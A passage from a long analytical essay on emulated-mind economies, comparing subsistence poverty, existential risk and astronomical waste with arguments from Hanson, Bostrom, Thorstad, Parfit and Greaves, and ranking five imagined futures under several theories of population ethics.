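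The entry illustrates the undesired kind with an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system but obey because the others would kill them if they didn't.

A subsistence economy could arise without such strange rules. Each lineage might prefer a world with fewer copies and more leisure, but a lineage that cuts back alone loses its customers to the others. If owners forced emulated minds to work, the dystopia would be enforced. If the minds were contented workaholics, as Hanson expects, the dystopia might be desired, or might not be a dystopia at all.

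If selection left mostly minds who were happy with an undesired dystopia, it could also become a desired one without getting any better. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi avoids this problem by calling a future "evolutionary" if competition takes it in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen before the competition began.

His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Copying could similarly make emulated minds more numerous but individually worse off. But farming eventually led to cities, science and modern medicine, so a future that nobody chose needn't be an existential catastrophe.

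### Suffering that is vast but temporary

If a trillion minds ran at 1,000 times human speed during the year or two that Hanson expects their age to last, they would live through 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years in one calendar year. Roughly 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever been born, and if they lived for 30 years on average, all human life so far adds up to about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> years. The emulated minds would experience about 300 times as much in a single calendar year.

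If most emulated minds had bad lives, that year could contain far more suffering than all of human history. It might still not count as an existential catastrophe, because a good future could begin the next year and the harm would then not be permanent. Bostrom's revised grid puts disasters that crush people for many generations in a separate box next to the existential ones. The suffering would belong in that box, because a thousand subjective years is long enough for ten consecutive careers of a century each.

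Greaves describes a more extreme case, in which a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and gives them lives of unmitigated torture. There are more victims than the expected number of people from 2200 onward, but they have no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. This is an existential catastrophe if the definition is based purely on expected value. Greaves thinks we might want the definition to require permanence as well, because the dangers people actually worry about would lower welfare across the whole future.

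One calendar year of misery among a trillion fast minds, or 10<sup>15</sup> years of experience, probably wouldn't be enough to match her case. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the human future includes only people on Earth, a billion at a time for a billion years, which comes to 10<sup>18</sup> years of life. To cancel half of that, each bad year would have to outweigh 500 good ones. But if the misery continued at the same scale for 1,000 calendar years, it would contain as much life as that entire future. Bostrom might still regard it as temporary, since he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available in the cosmos.

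A disaster counts as existential because of what it does to the rest of the future, so the worst disasters aren't necessarily existential. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could reasonably think it more important to prevent a temporary disaster of this size than a painless extinction.

### Could poverty cause an existential catastrophe?

A short period of poverty could still do permanent damage if it led to a war, a revolt or a lasting change in what minds value.

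Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity affects the likelihood of war in two ways. It increases what people could gain by robbing their neighbors, but it also makes them more satisfied with what they have. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger because people become satiated quickly. An economy of poor emulated minds would be bad on both counts, since it would have large fortunes to seize and many minds who need a little more money to keep existing. Assadi notes that quick satiation is part of present human psychology, which might change. Early emulations would at least start with that psychology.

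Shulman gives a further reason to expect war. When wages barely cover running costs, a group with even a modest advantage in productivity can outbid its rivals for hardware until they can't afford to exist. He expects self-sacrificing groups of copies to become dominant this way. In a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction, whoever strikes first might destroy the other but lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. A society of individuals who want to live would regard that as a terrible outcome, but self-sacrificing copies would regard it as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day. They could replace their losses using captured hardware, and would need little more than three doublings to restore their numbers.

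Such a war would be horrific, but it wouldn't necessarily end everything of value. Bostrom expects a general war for resources to involve shifting alliances, with minds on more than one side who value love and play. Some of them could end up in the winning coalition, and they would be secure if its members could bind themselves to it permanently. He assumes here that nobody uses a weapon that kills all intelligent life, which he calls "not an innocuous supposition." Backups in many places would make emulated minds hard to exterminate, though biological humans would be easier to kill.

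Revolt seems less likely to end in catastrophe, though a destitute mind has an obvious motive for it. If the lawyer expects to lose her hardware in a month, and a successful revolt would give her another century, she gains on average by joining if the chance of success is better than one in 1,200. A mind who expects another fifty years would need a chance better than one in two. These figures assume that she cares only about how long she lives and that she loses all her remaining time if the revolt fails.

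Poor emulations might rebel, but the owner of their hardware could pause them, which no employer could do to a hungry crowd. Much would depend on whether rebels could take control of computers they don't own. In a related discussion of computer security, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively suggest that publishing emulation technology openly would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. A poor rebel would also have trouble seizing power by making herself smarter. Bostrom described an upload who enhances its own intelligence, becomes vastly more capable than everyone else, and imposes its preferences on the future. That would take a lot of computing, so a rich lineage of copies seems more likely to attempt it than a poor one, unless the poor one stole the hardware.

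Changes in values are a more serious concern. Shulman argues that competition could force minds to accept alterations that make them more productive but might also drive them insane or change what they care about. Suppose each new alteration raises productivity by 5 percent and has a 1 percent chance of changing a mind's values in a way it would have rejected. Each time most workers adopt one, the pay for a given amount of work falls accordingly. A lineage that earns 50 percent more than its running cost could refuse eight alterations in a row without losing money, but one that earns only 1 percent more couldn't refuse any. A lineage that accepted 100 alterations would have about a 37 percent chance of keeping its original values.

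Prosperity may partly explain why competition shapes people's values less today. Assadi observes that many practices, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, survive even though they seem to disadvantage the countries that follow them. He gives two reasons for this, but they might not always hold. Wealth far above subsistence lets people pursue things other than survival, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate everything inefficient. The first reason would no longer apply under mass poverty, nor would the second if technological progress eventually slowed.

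Once values had changed, ending the competition wouldn't undo the damage, because the minds choosing the future would be products of that competition. So two years of poverty could cause the permanent damage that an existential risk requires.

Two years may be too short for selection to eliminate the less competitive lineages. If the most competitive lineages doubled every month and the others every 1.1 months, the competitive ones would gain on the rest by a factor of only about 4.5 in two years. That could change who dominates the economy, but it wouldn't eliminate anyone. Selection would act faster if employers replaced whole workforces at once, or if lenders had already chosen unusual people at the start. Minds with other values might also hide them for strategic reasons. Assadi mentions that some groups might compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe from rivals, and only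 then pursue what they care about.

He doesn't estimate how likely an unchosen future is, but he gives a way to calculate a minimum. A world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or technology that made defense much easier than attack could prevent such a future. Assuming it would be inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, if each had a 60 percent chance of being missing, given that the previous ones were, the minimum would be about 22 percent, before allowing for the chance that humanity goes extinct first.

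That would be a minimum for a future nobody chose. Such a future could turn out well, so the minimum is not an estimate of existential risk from poverty. Ending the poverty would not necessarily remove the danger either. If a government paid everyone's running costs but let lineages keep competing for power and territory, minds would be freer to refuse risky alterations, but the minds that accepted them could still gradually take over.

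## How does this poverty differ from astronomical waste?

Astronomical waste occurs when resources go unused, whereas destitution occurs when people have too few of them. Both can happen at once. An emulated lawyer could lose her hardware because she lacked a few watts of power, while nearly all the Sun's light escaped unused into space. But a civilization could also use every resource within reach and still have many poor people, or leave almost everything unused and have no poor people.

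### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with stars that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms." An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people with good lives, so each year before it does so is a lost opportunity. He estimates the loss from three rough figures for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

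- It contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, the resources of one star could supply about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second.
- A human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and simulating its surroundings shouldn't take much more.

Together the stars could supply 10<sup>55</sup> operations per second, enough to run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century lasts about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

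For readers who doubt that software could be a person, he repeats the calculation with biological humans. If an average star could support 10 billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain is very uncertain. At 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, one of the higher estimates in the 2008 roadmap, the number of emulated minds would fall to 10<sup>25</sup>. That is still a hundred times the biological figure, and Bostrom says it matters only that the numbers are huge. He counts only the supercluster, a small part of what a civilization might reach, because other civilizations could get to more distant regions first. If they used those regions well, our absence would waste less than we would estimate by simply counting stars.

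### Safety before speed

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even if each second of delay loses 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. Delay loses only a small part of a very long future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it.

Suppose the future will last *T* years and each settled year is equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total. Lowering existential risk by *p* saves a fraction *p* on average. The reduction in risk is therefore worth any delay shorter than

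*d* = *p* × *T*

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years. A decade's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* reaches a similar result without counting stars. The cosmos is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential value decayed each year. Waiting a decade would then lose about a billionth of that value. A 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe during that decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

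By the same arithmetic, delaying settlement for the sake of the minds who would live there would lose little of the future's value. On Bostrom's estimate, a century spent working out how to keep emulated minds from misery would mean 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. But a century is only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by more than that.

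Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying settlement of the cosmos. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, other writers usually mean the value lost by settling it badly or never. Shulman, for example, used the term for what humanity would lose if an asteroid wiped it out. The entry suggests calling this broader sense "astronomical stakes". The distinction matters for poverty because a slump that sets industry back 20 years causes waste in Bostrom's sense but loses only a tiny share of the future's value, while one that starts a war nobody survives causes waste in the broader sense and loses nearly all of it.

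### Full and poor, or empty and rich

The table uses Bostrom's figures to compare four imaginary civilizations.

| Civilization | Stars left unused | Standard of living |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people around one star | Nearly all | Comfortable |
| 10<sup>25</sup> emulated minds around one star | Nearly all | Subsistence |
| 10<sup>38</sup> emulated minds across the supercluster | None | Subsistence |
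| 10<sup>36</sup> emulated minds across the supercluster | None | 100 times running cost |

The first two civilizations each occupy one star out of 10<sup>13</sup>, so someone who cared only about unused resources would rank them equally. If poverty were the only concern, the first would be preferable to the third, even though the third supports 10<sup>28</sup> times as many people.

Settling other star systems could also multiply the number of destitute people. If one in a million of the 10<sup>38</sup> minds couldn't pay its running cost, there would be 10<sup>32</sup> destitute minds, compared with roughly 10<sup>11</sup> humans who have ever been born. A smaller civilization could have far fewer destitute people even if its rate of destitution were much higher.

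Bostrom's larger figure is for a universe where everyone lives at subsistence. He gets 10<sup>38</sup> by dividing all the available computing by the minimum a mind needs, so nobody has anything left to save or to spend on running faster. The fourth civilization gives each mind 100 times as much, so its population is a hundredth of the size. Whether this is wasteful depends on how much the extra resources improve each life. The smaller population has more total welfare if each life is more than 100 times as good, but if the extra resources mostly go to bigger virtual palaces, using them to run more minds might do more good.

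So a civilization can use every star and still lose most of the value it could have had. Bostrom says his argument also works for people who value friendship, noble character and beauty as well as pleasure. By that standard, a civilization that used every star to support 10<sup>38</sup> lonely minds doing dull work would be using the stars poorly.

### Would the missing lives be good ones?

The 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second are a loss only if they would have been worth living. Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that they would have been, because people commonly suppose that present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimal conditions for a good life.

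Those who can provide good conditions may not do so. An owner who profits from miserable copies may leave them miserable even if able to make them happy. A free lineage may be unable to afford happiness if it slows the work. The reasons to doubt that life at subsistence would be good are therefore also reasons to doubt this assumption.

If the average life has welfare *w*, each second of delay loses 10<sup>29</sup> × *w* in welfare. Suppose 60 percent of emulated minds have lives worth +1 and 40 percent have lives worth −2. The average is then −0.2, so each second of delay prevents more harm than good, and the enormous population strengthens the case for delay. If *w* is positive but tiny, say 0.001, each second of delay still loses 10<sup>26</sup> units of welfare.

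We therefore can't judge from the number of possible lives alone whether it is bad or good that stars go unused. Bostrom's conclusion would change little if his brain estimate were off by a factor of a trillion, but it would reverse if average welfare were negative instead of positive.

### How a race can burn resources

Competition could also use up resources without supporting many lives. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds," ships that reach a star, build a colony and launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system against ships traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists who stay to enjoy one system reach the next one late, so after enough generations everyone at the frontier descends from those who moved on fastest.

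These colonists may have immense resources, but they too face a subsistence limit, because competition makes them use any surplus to spread faster. If two of a colony's seeds typically survived, the colony could launch a little sooner or make its ships faster, accept more losses, and still replace itself. Colonies that did so would pull ahead. Hanson concludes that, at a stable front, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives on average to found a new colony.

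Colonists would also devote many resources to protecting their ships. Suppose dust and radiation are equally dangerous all along the route, and a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving. A seed twice as hard faces as much danger over the whole trip as a plain seed faces over half of it, so its chance of arriving is the square root of the plain seed's, which is one in a million. Each hard seed is then worth a million plain ones, and a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on it.

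Colonists in a hurry use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that take a long time to produce benefits, which might include capturing most of a star's light. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If a star could support minds for a billion years and the colonists leave after a thousand, they use only a millionth of that time. Such a civilization could span galaxies and waste nearly all the resources within its reach, while containing hardly anyone who was free to spend resources on living well.

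Several features of the model make this outcome less certain. Slower settlers with different values might live on what the first wave leaves behind, though Hanson says he hasn't analyzed this possibility carefully. A second wave traveling at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders and spare the interior. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

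Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many chances to act. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses a proposal in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Values would then have far fewer chances to drift, so what the first senders wanted would matter more. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

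### How long would the future last?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual calculations greatly exaggerate what humanity stands to lose. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines Bostrom's later claim that, given a billion-year future on Earth with 10<sup>16</sup> lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that to last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of this, it must keep the risk to no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

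A constant existential risk greatly reduces the expected number of future lives. One estimate of the number of lives in a settled Milky Way is 10<sup>36</sup>. Thorstad calculates that the expected number falls to about 10<sup>27</sup> if the risk is 1 percent per century, and to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> if it is 20 percent.

It also changes the comparison between safety and speed. The formula *d* = *p* × *T* still roughly holds if *T* is the average time until a catastrophe. Discounting, which gives later lives less weight, shortens *T* in a similar way.

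| Assumption | *T* | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| The future lasts a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 percent risk per century | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 20 percent risk per century | 500 years | 5 years |
| No further risk, 1 percent discount per year | 100 years | 1 year |

In these figures, every settled year has equal value. If settlement keeps spreading, later years are worth more, so the table understates the value of safety. Bostrom's figure of ten million years still clearly depends on humanity becoming very safe at some point.

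The usual reply is that risk might fall. The Time of Perils Hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Even a 1 percent chance of reaching the full 10<sup>36</sup> lives would be worth 10<sup>34</sup> lives on average, ten million times Thorstad's figure for 1 percent risk. But risk would have to stay low essentially forever, and Thorstad doubts the hypothesis.

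Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked other forum users for replies. One commenter posted an interview in which Thorstad described his approach as "shedding zeros." He said people who start with an advantage of 10 or 15 orders of magnitude can lose several to any one objection and still be ahead, but perhaps not if all the objections are combined. Another commenter quoted the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who found that the case for prioritizing the far future looks strong for anyone willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For everyone else, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious. This seems a fair summary of the dispute.

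High risk also reduces the expected number of destitute minds in the distant future, because any minds are less likely to exist then. It reduces concern about the first emulated minds much less. If they would otherwise arrive within a century, a 20 percent risk of catastrophe before they do still leaves an 80 percent chance that they will exist and may need help.

### Would anyone fill the stars?

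Thorstad's other main complaint is that people confuse how many lives a region could support with how many it will. Birth rates fall as countries get richer. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more humans will be born, according to one projection.

He also doubts that settlement would be fast. Settlers with a whole new planet have little reason to leave it. If a colony takes 1,000 years to become crowded and the next star is five light-years away, settlement spreads at about 0.5 percent of the speed of light, while the speed in a more optimistic model is 10 percent. At one-twentieth of that speed, people would have reached only one eight-thousandth of the volume at any given date.

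These are good reasons to expect fewer biological humans, but emulated minds might behave very differently. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates and acknowledges that minds programmed to value expansion may be far more likely to approach the maximum. In the discussion that Mathers started, Ryan Greenblatt notes that various people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes it. So the demographic objection is weakest where poverty is most likely. If copying continues until incomes reach subsistence, minds will fill whatever space they can afford. If emulated minds lose interest in copying, as rich humans have lost interest in large families, more stars will stay empty and fewer minds will be poor.

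People may also never leave the solar system. Hanson argues in *The Great Filter* that interstellar settlement seems technically feasible, though well beyond present abilities, because we can already envision the technologies it would need. The lack of visible signs of other civilizations gives some reason for doubt. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter near each star intercepted less than 1 percent of its light. Civilizations may be very rare, or the wave of colonists Hanson describes may have passed through long ago, but settlement could also be harder than it looks.

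If nobody settles another star, Bostrom's figure falls by a factor of 10<sup>13</sup>. That would remove nearly all the waste that faster progress could prevent. It would do little to reduce the danger of poverty, since on his assumptions the Sun alone could power 10<sup>25</sup> emulated minds. A single large data center might be enough to run a million copies of the lawyer, who could all lose their jobs.

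### Do distant or additional lives count for less?

Bostrom's argument requires a moral view that adds up lives and gives each the same weight, however far in the future it is and however many others already exist. He thinks the argument still holds if both conditions are relaxed somewhat, but a constant discount rate soon outweighs any number of lives. At 1 percent a year, 10<sup>38</sup> lives 8,700 years from now count for about as much as one life today.

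Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, and it is hard to see why the date alone should make someone's pain less important. Discounting also does little to weaken concern about emulated minds who might exist fairly soon, because at the same rate a mind living 50 years from now keeps about 60 percent of its weight. Discounting usually depends on calendar time, and a mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a subjective century in about five weeks. An early economy of fast minds could therefore contain an enormous amount of poverty within years that discounting barely affects.

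A different response is that the value of good lives has a ceiling. Suppose total value approaches the ceiling as lives are added, and reaches half of it at a trillion lives. A population of 10<sup>25</sup> around one star would then fall short of the ceiling by only about one part in 10<sup>13</sup>, and filling every other star would add almost nothing. Bostrom considers a mild version, in which diversity is part of what matters and gets harder to increase as population grows. He answers that his conclusion still holds if some other significant part of value is additive.

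Someone can accept a limit on how much value good lives add in total without accepting a limit on how bad suffering can be in total. If suffering had such a limit, the trillionth destitute lawyer would matter much less than the first, although being erased would be just as bad for her. Someone who thinks that extra happiness matters less the more there is, but that extra suffering always matters equally, would worry less about leaving space unsettled and just as much about poverty.

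Wei Dai suggested in 2014 that the waste possible in our universe might be too small to care about, and restated the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). It applies to people who are unsure which moral view is right. One part of such a person might want as many good lives as possible, while another cares mostly about people close to her. Before knowing the size of the universe, the two parts could have agreed that the first would have more influence if the universe could support unimaginably more lives, and less if it couldn't. Our universe seems to be one of the smaller possibilities, so perhaps she should now give the first part less influence.

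Nobody made this deal, and Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. If the argument works, it weakens only some of the reasons for caring about destitute minds. Concern based on adding up the suffering of 10<sup>32</sup> strangers would lose influence, as would concern about empty stars, while loyalty to a particular emulated friend who can't pay her rent would gain influence.

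## How does a loss of welfare differ from a loss of future value?

A loss of welfare has a victim, someone whose life goes worse than it would have gone. An emulated lawyer suffers such a loss if a creditor erases her when she would otherwise have had many more good years. A loss of future value means that the future as a whole goes worse than it could have gone. This loss may have no victim, because the people who would have enjoyed the better future may never exist.

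Extinction causes both losses, since everyone alive loses the rest of their life and nobody lives afterward. But either loss can occur without the other. Suppose the creditor uses the lawyer's hardware to run a new mind whose life goes even better than hers would have. The lawyer loses the rest of her life, yet the future contains more welfare than if she had lived. If a civilization settles the stars a century late, the future contains fewer good lives, but perhaps nobody's life has gone worse. Neither loss occurs if the lawyer decides against making a copy and the spare hardware runs a stranger who is as happy as the copy would have been.

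On the total view, the creditor who replaced the lawyer improved the world. Most people would say he wronged her and that the newcomer had no comparable claim to exist. Much of the dispute over how to rank poverty, existential risk and astronomical waste is about how far to generalize from that reaction.

### Five futures compared

Suppose a trillion emulated people are alive today. Each has had 50 units of welfare so far and can expect 50 more. If all goes well, 10<sup>38</sup> people will then live in each century, which is Bostrom's figure for the Virgo Supercluster, and each will have a lifetime welfare of +100. This lasts for ten million centuries, so 10<sup>45</sup> people live in all and the good future is worth 10<sup>47</sup> units. Five things could happen instead:

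- **A, extinction:** everyone dies painlessly today.
- **B, erasure and recovery:** the trillion die painlessly, but a handful of survivors rebuild and the good future arrives on schedule.
- **C, endless subsistence:** as many people live as in the good future, but each life is worth only +1.
- **D, delay:** the good future starts a century late and ends when it would have ended anyway.
- **E, endless misery:** the same as C, except that each life is worth −1.

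In C, D and E, the trillion people alive today live out their lives as expected.

Theories of population ethics disagree about these cases. Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Let *N* be the number of people who ever live and *Q* their average lifetime welfare. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes the total view, which values an outcome at *N* × *Q*, and the average view, which values it at *Q* alone. A critical-level view values it at *N* × (*Q* − α), where α is the welfare a new life must exceed to make the world better. In the table, α is 10.

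The table's person-affecting view counts gains and losses only for people who will exist whatever happens (here, the trillion), except that it also counts creating a bad life as bad. Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering. The last column uses the strictest kind, which ignores happiness, so we need separate amounts of happiness and suffering for each life. Suppose a life at +100 has 101 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, a life at +1 has 3 of happiness and 2 of suffering, and a life at −1 has 2 of happiness and 3 of suffering.

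| Case | Total | Average | Critical level of 10 | Person-affecting | Future suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Extinction | −5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 50 | −5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | −5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0 |
| B. Erasure and recovery | 10<sup>47</sup> − 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | just under 100 | 9 × 10<sup>46</sup> − 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | −5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | −10<sup>45</sup> |
| C. Endless subsistence | 10<sup>45</sup> | 1 | −9 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 0 | −2 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
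| D. Delay | 10<sup>47</sup> − 10<sup>40</sup> | 100 | 9 × 10<sup>46</sup> − 9 × 10<sup>39</sup> | 0 | −10<sup>45</sup> + 10<sup>38</sup> |
| E. Endless misery | −10<sup>45</sup> | −1 | −1.1 × 10<sup>46</sup> | −10<sup>45</sup> | −3 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
| **Best to worst** | B, D, C, A, E | D, B, A, C, E | B, D, A, C, E | C and D tie, then A and B tie, then E | A, D, B, C, E |

The total and critical-level columns give the sum of what future people contribute, minus what the trillion lose. In C, for example, each of 10<sup>45</sup> lives contributes 1 on the total view but 1 − 10 = −9 on the critical-level view. The averages leave out animals and everyone who died before today.

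Comparing B and D shows most clearly how astronomical waste differs from harm. On the total view, the delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> × 100 = 10<sup>40</sup> units, while the erasure loses 10<sup>12</sup> × 50 = 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A century's delay is therefore about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as bad as a trillion deaths. On the person-affecting view, the deaths are terrible and the delay involves no loss. The total view's ranking of these outcomes is hard to believe, even though someone who accepts it can still think that rights forbid erasing anyone to avoid a delay.

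A and B are equally bad on the person-affecting view because the same trillion people lose the same amount. Parfit's claim that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99 percent depends on caring about the people who would never exist if everyone were killed.

If permanent poverty left lives just barely good, we would also have to choose a theory before we could say whether it was better or worse than extinction. Endless subsistence (C) is better than extinction (A) on the total and person-affecting views, and worse on the other three.

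Extinction ranks highest in the last column, which many people would take as a reason to reject the strictest suffering-focused view. A milder version multiplies suffering by some weight before subtracting it from happiness. With a weight of 2, a life at subsistence counts as 3 − 4 = −1, so C becomes worse than extinction, while a life in the good future still counts as 99. Any weight above 1.5 makes C worse than extinction, contrary to the total view, but the weight would have to exceed 101 to make the good future worse too.

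### Why endless subsistence looks repugnant

Case C raises the best-known objection to the total view, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. A future with a thousandth as many people as C, each at +100, is worth 10<sup>42</sup> × 100 = 10<sup>44</sup> units, so on the total view C is ten times as good.

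Parfit also reached the conclusion from premises that many of its opponents accept, so rejecting the total view doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose there are a billion people at +100, and we add another billion at +90 who affect nobody else. It is hard to see how this makes things worse, since the newcomers are glad to be alive and harm no one. Suppose we then move all two billion people to +96. That seems an improvement, because the average rises from 95 to 96 and everyone is equally well off. So two billion people at +96 seem better than one billion at +100. Applying both steps 113 times in the same proportions gives about 10<sup>43</sup> people with lives worth just under +1.

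In the copying that Hanson describes, each new lawyer lowers the wage of lawyers who already exist, so it isn't an innocent addition of this kind. Someone could therefore accept every step of Parfit's argument and still object to how an economy would reach C.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and try to explain away its repugnance. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, lists several explanations. People are bad at grasping how small amounts add up over enormous numbers. They may picture lives that are actually bad, such as a life of only "muzak and potatoes," Parfit's phrase for bland background music and dull food. They may also imagine belonging to each population and choose the one they would prefer to be in. The risk of picturing the wrong kind of life matters most for emulated minds, because their lives at subsistence could be worth +1, +80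 or less than nothing.

Parfit preferred to say that some goods are superior to others. As we move from a small, rich population toward a huge, poor one, the world first loses Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice, and no quantity of muzak and potatoes makes up for them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can arrange days in a series from wonderful to dull, each only about a pinprick worse than the one before. If some number of wonderful days is better than any number of dull ones, then somewhere in the series a tiny difference in quality must outweigh any difference in quantity. Parfit's view also applies awkwardly to emulated workers, because they could listen to Mozart for almost nothing if they had the time.

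### What the other theories cost

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it has implausible implications when lives are bad. In case E, doubling the population by adding people with a welfare of −0.5 would raise the average from −1 to −0.75, so creating 10<sup>45</sup> more miserable people would count as an improvement.

The average view also makes our choices depend on lives we can't affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that when there are enough such lives, many theories that don't simply add up the value of lives come to agree with theories that do. Suppose a vast number of animals or distant aliens have lives averaging +0.5. Extinction would then leave the universe's average at about +0.5, while C would raise it, so on the average view C would now be better than extinction, even though nothing about the emulated minds had changed.

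A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by counting lives at +1 as making the world worse. But enough of these lives can then count as worse than a smaller number of miserable ones. Suppose we could create either the 10<sup>45</sup> people of C or 10<sup>40</sup> people whose lives are torture at −1,000. With a critical level of 10, the tortured lives contribute about −10<sup>43</sup> and the mildly good ones −9 × 10<sup>45</sup>, so on this view we should create the tortured people. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Raising the critical level makes the problem worse, while lowering it brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion.

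Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a quantity that grows with population but never exceeds a ceiling. They behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many, so they have the same problems as the average view in large populations. Limiting the value of good lives but not the badness of bad ones creates a different problem. Suppose good lives can add a total of at most 10<sup>15</sup> units, and one emulated mind in a million is destitute and has a life worth −1. A society of a million could be very good, but a society of 10<sup>38</sup> would contain 10<sup>32</sup> destitute minds, which would make it far worse than nothing.

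A critical-range view seems to avoid more of these objections. On this view, adding a life with welfare between, say, 0 and 10 makes the world neither better nor worse, but it doesn't leave it exactly as good either, because the two outcomes can't be ranked. C is then neither better nor worse than extinction, E is clearly worse, and the good future is clearly better. *Population Ethics* points out the drawback that we can't say a small, idyllic world is better than a vast one of barely good lives.

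Every theory has some such drawback. Greaves explains that this is unavoidable, because several philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of principles that each seem compelling. She describes the choice of theory as a choice about which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. People who reject utilitarianism face the problem too. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) note in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it arises for any theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

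### Creating bad lives and failing to create good ones

Many people think it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create someone who would be happy. This view is called the procreative asymmetry. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people." The asymmetry underlies the person-affecting column of the table.

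Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* illustrates one reason to treat the two losses differently with a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty happy years and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so cannot have been wronged. If a different button creates someone who suffers, that person exists and has good reason to object. By this reasoning, an emulated slave could complain about her owner's decision to copy her, but nobody could complain if space were never settled.

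This neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose the lawyer could make a copy whose life would be worth +5 or one whose life would be worth +100. If each option is exactly as good as making no copy, then the two are equally good, but the second is plainly better. The philosopher John Broome raised this objection. Defenders of neutrality usually answer that we can't rank the outcome with an extra happy person against the outcome without them.

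Parfit's non-identity problem is harder to answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman who conceives now will have a child with a permanent disability, and if she waits a few months she will have a different child without one. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for the first child, who would then never exist. Case C has the same structure. If its people are different from the people of the good future, none of them could have had a better life, so the table gives C a loss of 0. That is the least believable number in the table, because someone deciding today between the two futures would surely have a strong reason to choose the good one.

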